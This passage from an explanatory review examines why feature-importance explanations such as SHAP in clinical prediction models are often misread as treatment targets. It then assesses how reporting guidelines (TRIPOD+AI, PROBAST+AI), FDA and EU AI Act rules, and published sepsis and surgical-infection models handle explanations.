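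*Causal ML guides lower risk care outreach*, from the same project, reports that the ratio of observed to expected outcomes among comparable low-risk patients fell from 0.97 before the trial to 0.79 during it. This 19% fall is about three times the 6% difference between the randomised groups, so much of it probably had another cause. The trial had no group of patients chosen by risk, so it could not show which way of choosing patients is better.

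The University of Michigan designed a trial, *Hospital Readmissions Risk Prediction and Prevention (HARPP)*, to compare three scores for choosing which patients to phone after discharge: LACE, a simple readmission score; Epic's readmission model; and HARPP, which also estimates the likelihood of benefit. A lottery decides who gets a call, so researchers can compare called and uncalled patients among those each score would have picked. The university plans to adopt the best-performing score but has not published results.

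Chen, Chang and Wiens (2025), in *Conditional Front-door Adjustment for Heterogeneous Treatment Assignment Effect Estimation Under Non-adherence*, estimate the effect of assigning a treatment, whether or not the patient takes it up. This is the right quantity for a hospital deciding which patients to phone, because it cannot control who answers.

Better targeting of follow-up calls will achieve little if the calls don't work. A randomised trial at Vanderbilt University found that a phone call alone was not enough to prevent readmissions (VUMC News, *Follow up calls don't impact readmission, mortality rates*, 2020). The calls could still have helped a small group of patients without changing the average much, but a model would have to identify that group before the calls could be targeted to them.

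### Hidden confounding, small trials and single patients

Unmeasured confounding is always possible when a model estimates a treatment effect from health records. Developers can check the estimate against trial results where these exist. A model fails this check if, for example, it estimates that blood pressure tablets raise a risk that trials found they lower. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because the average effect can be right while the effects for particular kinds of patient are wrong. PREDICT Breast avoids this confounding by taking the treatment effect from trials.

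Trials large enough to show an average benefit are usually too small to show who benefits more. In the tablets example, a trial would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the overall reduction from 10% to 8%. It would need about 12,500 in each group to detect that the benefit is 3 percentage points in people with long-standing hypertension and 1 point in people without it. Pooling several trials helps, and so does assuming the relative effect is the same for everyone until there is good evidence against it.

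Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so even a perfect model predicts only an average benefit over similar people, and each patient's own benefit remains uncertain. Among 100 people with the profile in the example, tablets prevent about two events, but the model cannot identify which two people benefit. Half of the people with this profile have a benefit of 3 points and half have 1, and the model cannot place a patient in either half unless someone asks about their history. A doctor choosing a treatment can still use the average, and would otherwise have to guess it.

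A model could correctly estimate patients' risks with and without treatment but not improve their outcomes, because doctors were already treating the right patients or because they ignored its advice. To test whether patients fare better, van Geloven and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals to use the model or to make decisions as before.

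## What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

Hospitals often have no trial of a model's effect on patients when they decide whether to use it, so they rely on what its developers have published. Reporting guidelines and regulations influence what that includes. Current guidance covers predictive accuracy in detail and explanations much less, and it barely addresses whether a factor listed in an explanation is worth treating.

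### Describing a model

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. It replaced a 2015 version and provides a checklist of 27 items, with 52 subitems, that authors should report. It neither prescribes how to build a model nor grades the result.

Two subitems are directly relevant to treatment. Authors should describe the target population, the intended users and the model's purpose in the care pathway (item 3b). They should also report any treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, if relevant (item 6c). For example, a reader who learns that New Zealand's PREDICT equations include blood pressure tablets as an input may ask why those patients were taking them.

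None of the 52 subitems in the TRIPOD+AI checklist concerns feature importance or causal interpretation. Authors have to define their predictors, explain how they chose the initial ones and publish the full model, but they do not have to name the variant of SHAP they used or explain what readers may conclude from its results. A paper could therefore satisfy the checklist and still recommend albumin infusions because albumin ranked first. Collins and colleagues note that prediction studies are prone to overinterpretation, or "spin", and expect fuller reporting to reduce it. Fuller reporting seems likely to reduce exaggerated claims of accuracy, but it is less likely to prevent causal misreadings, because a reader can have every number in the paper and still misunderstand what the ranking means.

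Item 12e of the checklist covers measures of model performance and item 14 covers fairness, but *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* says that both require transparent explanation. A developer who relied on that account might think that adding a SHAP plot fulfils a reporting requirement.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) presents an updated tool for scoring how completely papers follow the guideline, and the imagined albumin paper could get the maximum score.

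### What "risk of bias" covers

A companion tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), helps readers judge a model's quality with 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it. Assessors ask, for example, whether the sample was large enough and whether information from the test data leaked into the training data. They then rate the concern about quality, or the risk of bias, as low, high or unclear.

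"Bias" here means systematic error in the estimate of a model's predictive performance, whereas epidemiologists studying a treatment use the word for error in the estimated effect. A rating of "low risk of bias" therefore applies to the performance figures, not to any SHAP plot published with them. In the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues, the performance figures were accurate, but insulin ranked first by SHAP even though it had no effect on the disease.

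The treatment question fits better under PROBAST+AI's separate rating for applicability, where assessors compare the participants, predictors and outcome with their own intended use of the model. For example, the models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation all used only patients already on the machine. An assessor who wants to decide whom to put on it could reasonably record a high concern, because the participants do not match that use.

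The problem with the tablets box in PREDICT would be harder for an assessor to catch. The participants, predictors and outcome all suit a New Zealand general practice, and the problem arises only when a doctor unticks the box to see what stopping the tablets would do. Moons and colleagues allow assessors to examine further aspects of a study, but an assessor would have to know about this problem already to look for it.

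### Naming the decision and the risk

Van Geloven and colleagues observe that papers seldom specify how predictions should support treatment decisions, and that medical guidelines recommend models for this purpose without explaining how to use them, a gap they want to close. For instance, the American Joint Committee on Cancer's criteria for prediction models allow a model to include treatments as predictors or leave them out.

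Van Geloven and colleagues propose that developers name the treatment decision before they build the model and define the risk to match it. Statisticians call such a definition an estimand, meaning the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. It should describe the role of treatment and distinguish patients already on treatment from those just starting and those who start later. They suggest adding this description to TRIPOD and PROBAST, and they want developers to tell users what the model is intended for. PROBAST+AI has no question about this, but its experts held their consensus meeting in October 2023, before the proposal appeared, so the omission is not a rejection of it.

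Applied to three models from earlier sections, the statements might look like this.

| Model | Decision in view | Risk the model estimates | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT (New Zealand) | How to manage a patient's cardiovascular risk | Five-year risk under usual care, given the drugs the patient already takes | What happens if the patient stops the tablets |
| QRISK3 | Whether to offer a statin | Ten-year risk under past prescribing, including statins started later | The risk if the patient never takes a statin |
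| Keogh and van Geloven's liver model | Who should get an available liver | Three-year risk with a transplant now, and with no transplant at all | Whether to decline this liver and wait for another |

Only the liver model predicts risk under interventions. The first two statements would still help, because a doctor could see from them that the risk on the screen is slightly different from the one needed for the decision. If a model cannot be used to guide treatment, van Geloven and colleagues say it could be restricted to other purposes, such as planning care or offering psychological support.

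However, the proposal by van Geloven and colleagues covers the predicted risk and includes no reporting item for the explanation shown with it. The liver model's estimand could be stated perfectly and its SHAP plot could rank a blood test first, yet correcting that test result might do nothing for the patient.

### Checklists for the explanation itself

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for feature attribution. It is not specific to medicine, and they offer it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not as an agreed standard. Authors would state which output they are explaining, what counts as a feature, which reference population they compare with and how the method treats features it leaves out. They would also report whether the explanation changes when the model or its training data are scrambled, and measures of the explanation's stability and faithfulness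 to the model.

The item on left-out features would show readers whether a paper used the conditional or the marginal method, which they can't tell if it reports only "the SHAP value of albumin". In the invented hospital, the conditional method gives albumin some credit and the marginal method gives it none, for the same patient and model.

The checklist has no separate item for causality. Sarpong and Commey discuss causality elsewhere in their survey and list claims that they say have appeared in published papers, including that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". In the checklist, causality fits only under the last item, where authors name the known failure modes that apply to their setting, and they could easily overlook it. In their worked example, a credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey warn about the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio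 but do not mention causal misreading.

The remedy suggested for causal misreading, causal Shapley values together with a causal diagram, is also weaker than it sounds. Those values still explain the model's output, and they did not correct Martin and Haufe's breakfast example.

Two of the checks in *Ten key considerations* are more relevant to choosing treatment targets. In a stability test, developers repeat the SHAP analysis on, say, 1,000 random resamples of the data and reject models whose leading features keep changing rank or direction. In a causal plausibility check, they reject a model if its explanations depend mainly on predictors with no credible biological or clinical mechanism.

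Albumin in the invented hospital would pass both checks, stability and a credible mechanism. The 25-point difference in risk between patients with low and normal albumin has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so low albumin would raise the predicted risk in practically every resample. That shows the pattern is not a fluke of sampling. Albumin's credible mechanism is a reason to run a trial, but HDL cholesterol had one too, and large trials of drugs that raised it were mostly disappointing.

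The plausibility test can also reject a model that predicts correctly. The pneumonia models could have failed such a test because they linked asthma to a lower risk of death, although that pattern was real and a good reason to find out how doctors had treated patients with asthma.

### American rules: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

Regulators have focused on another danger, that clinicians will follow software they cannot check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions, so its developer does not need a review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

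The FDA explained how it interprets these conditions in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. It also recommends that they explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was developed from and how well it performed in validation. The revision is more lenient in some respects. For example, when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only that one and otherwise qualifies.

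The word "basis" is hard to apply to machine-learning models. If software applies a treatment guideline, its basis is the guideline and the trials behind it, which a doctor can look up. A machine-learning model often has no such source, and the easiest substitute to show is a list of contributing factors. The condition therefore gives developers a commercial reason to display such a list, even though it may not satisfy the FDA.

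A list of the factors behind a prediction can help a doctor notice errors, such as a potassium of 9 that came from a faulty blood sample. But those factors are not the grounds for a treatment. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, the program chose the recommended treatment in a separate step, so the SHAP chart that clinicians reviewed did not show the basis for it.

An adequate basis for a treatment recommendation would include the expected benefit, the kind of study it comes from and the patients that study covered. The developers of PREDICT Breast can supply this because they took the treatment effects from pooled trials. Other developers could do the same under the FDA's condition, but they would need an estimate of benefit, and software for calculating SHAP values cannot produce one.

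A second set of American rules covers electronic health record software. The federal certification programme's requirements for "predictive decision support interventions" took effect in January 2025. If a certified supplier provides a predictive model with its software, the supplier must let users see a standard set of facts about the model, including its intended use, its intended patients and users, and whether it should inform, augment or replace clinical judgement. The supplier must also describe out-of-scope uses, known risks and limitations, and measures of validity and fairness.

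The out-of-scope entry would be a natural place to state that the listed factors are not treatment targets. The rules do not specifically require this, and a supplier could fill in the entry with only warnings about children or pregnant women. In December 2025 the government office that runs the programme proposed removing these disclosures, often called model cards, as part of a wider cut in certification requirements.

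### European rules: transparency and explanations for patients

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes many medical devices that contain AI as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must state the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible for it must be able to interpret the output correctly and guard against over-relying on it.

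One could argue that reading a feature ranking as a list of treatments is a misinterpretation, and that the instructions should therefore warn against it. The articles do not explicitly require such a warning, and whether one is needed will depend largely on how standards bodies and regulators interpret them.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer uses the system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's third annex, such as those used for emergency patient triage or for public authorities' decisions about eligibility for health services. The list does not include ordinary treatment decisions,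 so a patient whose doctor consults a risk calculator in a clinic would usually have no claim under this article.

Even where the right to an explanation applies, an accurate explanation can leave out the most important fact. Suppose an emergency department used the old pneumonia model for triage and sent a patient with asthma home. The hospital could truthfully say that the model estimated a low risk of death and that asthma lowered the estimate. The patient would still not know that the estimate was based entirely on data from people treated in hospital.

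The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date its requirements would begin to apply to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The American disclosure rules are also under revision, so developers need to check which version of either set of rules is in force before relying on it.

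### Explanations in published models

Published models come with explanations far more often than with evidence about their use. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of AI models for adults with sepsis in intensive care.

| Feature of the study | Studies, of 75 |
|---|---|
| Reported some form of explainability | 64 (85%) |
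| Reported calibration | 38 (51%) |
| Assessed clinical utility, for example with decision curves | 37 (49%) |
| Tested the model on outside data | 27 (36%) |
| Evaluated the model prospectively | 3 (4%) |

So developers were more likely to explain a model's predictions than to check whether the predicted risks matched the observed ones. Mazza and colleagues judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the researchers analysed the data. The small number of prospective evaluations matters most for explanations, because a study of old records can show which features a model used but not what a clinician did after seeing them.

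Mazza and colleagues call for future tools to be "clinically actionable" and for researchers to test them prospectively. Such testing would show in what sense a tool is actionable. A model can be useful for identifying patients who need closer monitoring even if none of its features is a treatment target.

*Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the explanations used for 98 models, from 77 studies, that predict infection at or near a surgical wound. The review included only models with an explanation covering all patients, so it cannot show how common explanations are. Forty of the models were black boxes that researchers explained afterwards. The most common approach, used for 18 of those 40, was to apply SHAP to a model that combines many simpler ones.

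Of the 98 models, 72 predicted future infections and 26 detected possible existing ones. In the detection models that grouped all types of surgical infection together, the leading predictors were mainly clinical interventions after the operation, because staff order tests and start treatment when they suspect an infection. These features may be excellent for finding cases in hospital records, but they make no sense as treatment targets, since withholding an antibiotic does not prevent the infection that prompted it. Clinicians also cannot treat administrative codes, which were among the key predictors of superficial infections.

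Sun and colleagues found that many papers did not fully define their features or justify the choice of explanation method. They conclude that these omissions, together with limited clinical relevance, made the results harder to interpret and act on. They recommend developing reporting frameworks with clinicians and checking that explanations are faithful to the model and clinically relevant.

These would be improvements, but they would not be enough to help clinicians choose appropriate interventions, which is one purpose the review gives for explanations. A completely faithful explanation of a model that detects infections would still rank the antibiotic near the top. To choose an intervention, clinicians also need evidence of what it does, which neither faithfulness nor relevance provides.

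### Do authors follow their own disclaimers?

Some recent papers state that SHAP values are not causal effects. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, the study of live births after fertility treatment, includes a passage explaining this, although TRIPOD+AI, which it follows, does not require one. The paper also rates its own risk of bias as "low-to-moderate" using the original PROBAST, which has no such grade.

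Most of the paper's practical advice is consistent with the disclaimer, because it does not assume that any feature affects the chance of a live birth. The paper suggests using the predictions in counselling, for instance to discuss the prospects of an older woman with good embryos. It also recommends that clinics prioritize recording the eight predictors in the model, while noting that these are not necessarily the main causes of a live birth.

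The paper's wording is less careful elsewhere. It promises "clinically actionable" explanations and describes SHAP as a source of actionable insights for clinicians. A reader looking for something to act on would soon notice the features a clinic controls, such as the treatment protocol, the choice between fresh and frozen embryos, and the number of embryos transferred.

Embryo quality, the second most important feature, also includes a treatment decision, because its five levels combine the quality of the embryos with the number the clinic transferred.

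| Level | Embryos transferred | Of high quality | Average SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | +0.42 |

Women with two good embryos available may have a better outlook anyway, so the step from level 3 to level 5 does not show that transferring two good embryos is better than transferring one. A clinic could also freeze the second embryo and transfer it later. The model's outcome is at least one live baby from a single egg collection, which does not account for the added dangers of a twin pregnancy. The paper does not recommend transferring two embryos, and it defines the feature in full, as TRIPOD+AI requires. Without that definition, readers could not see that "quality" includes a decision by the clinic.

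*Ten key considerations* likewise warns that features with high SHAP values may reflect confounding or faults in the data. Consistent with this warning, it does not recommend changing sedatives or potassium, two of the leading predictors in its *E. coli* example. Yet it praises that model's web calculator, which displays SHAP charts for individual patients, as an example of how interpretability can support clinical decisions in real time, but does not specify which decisions.

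The person using the calculator may never see a warning in a journal article. If a note like the one in Tešić and Hahn's salary experiment also works on clinicians, it should appear on the screen that shows the ranking.
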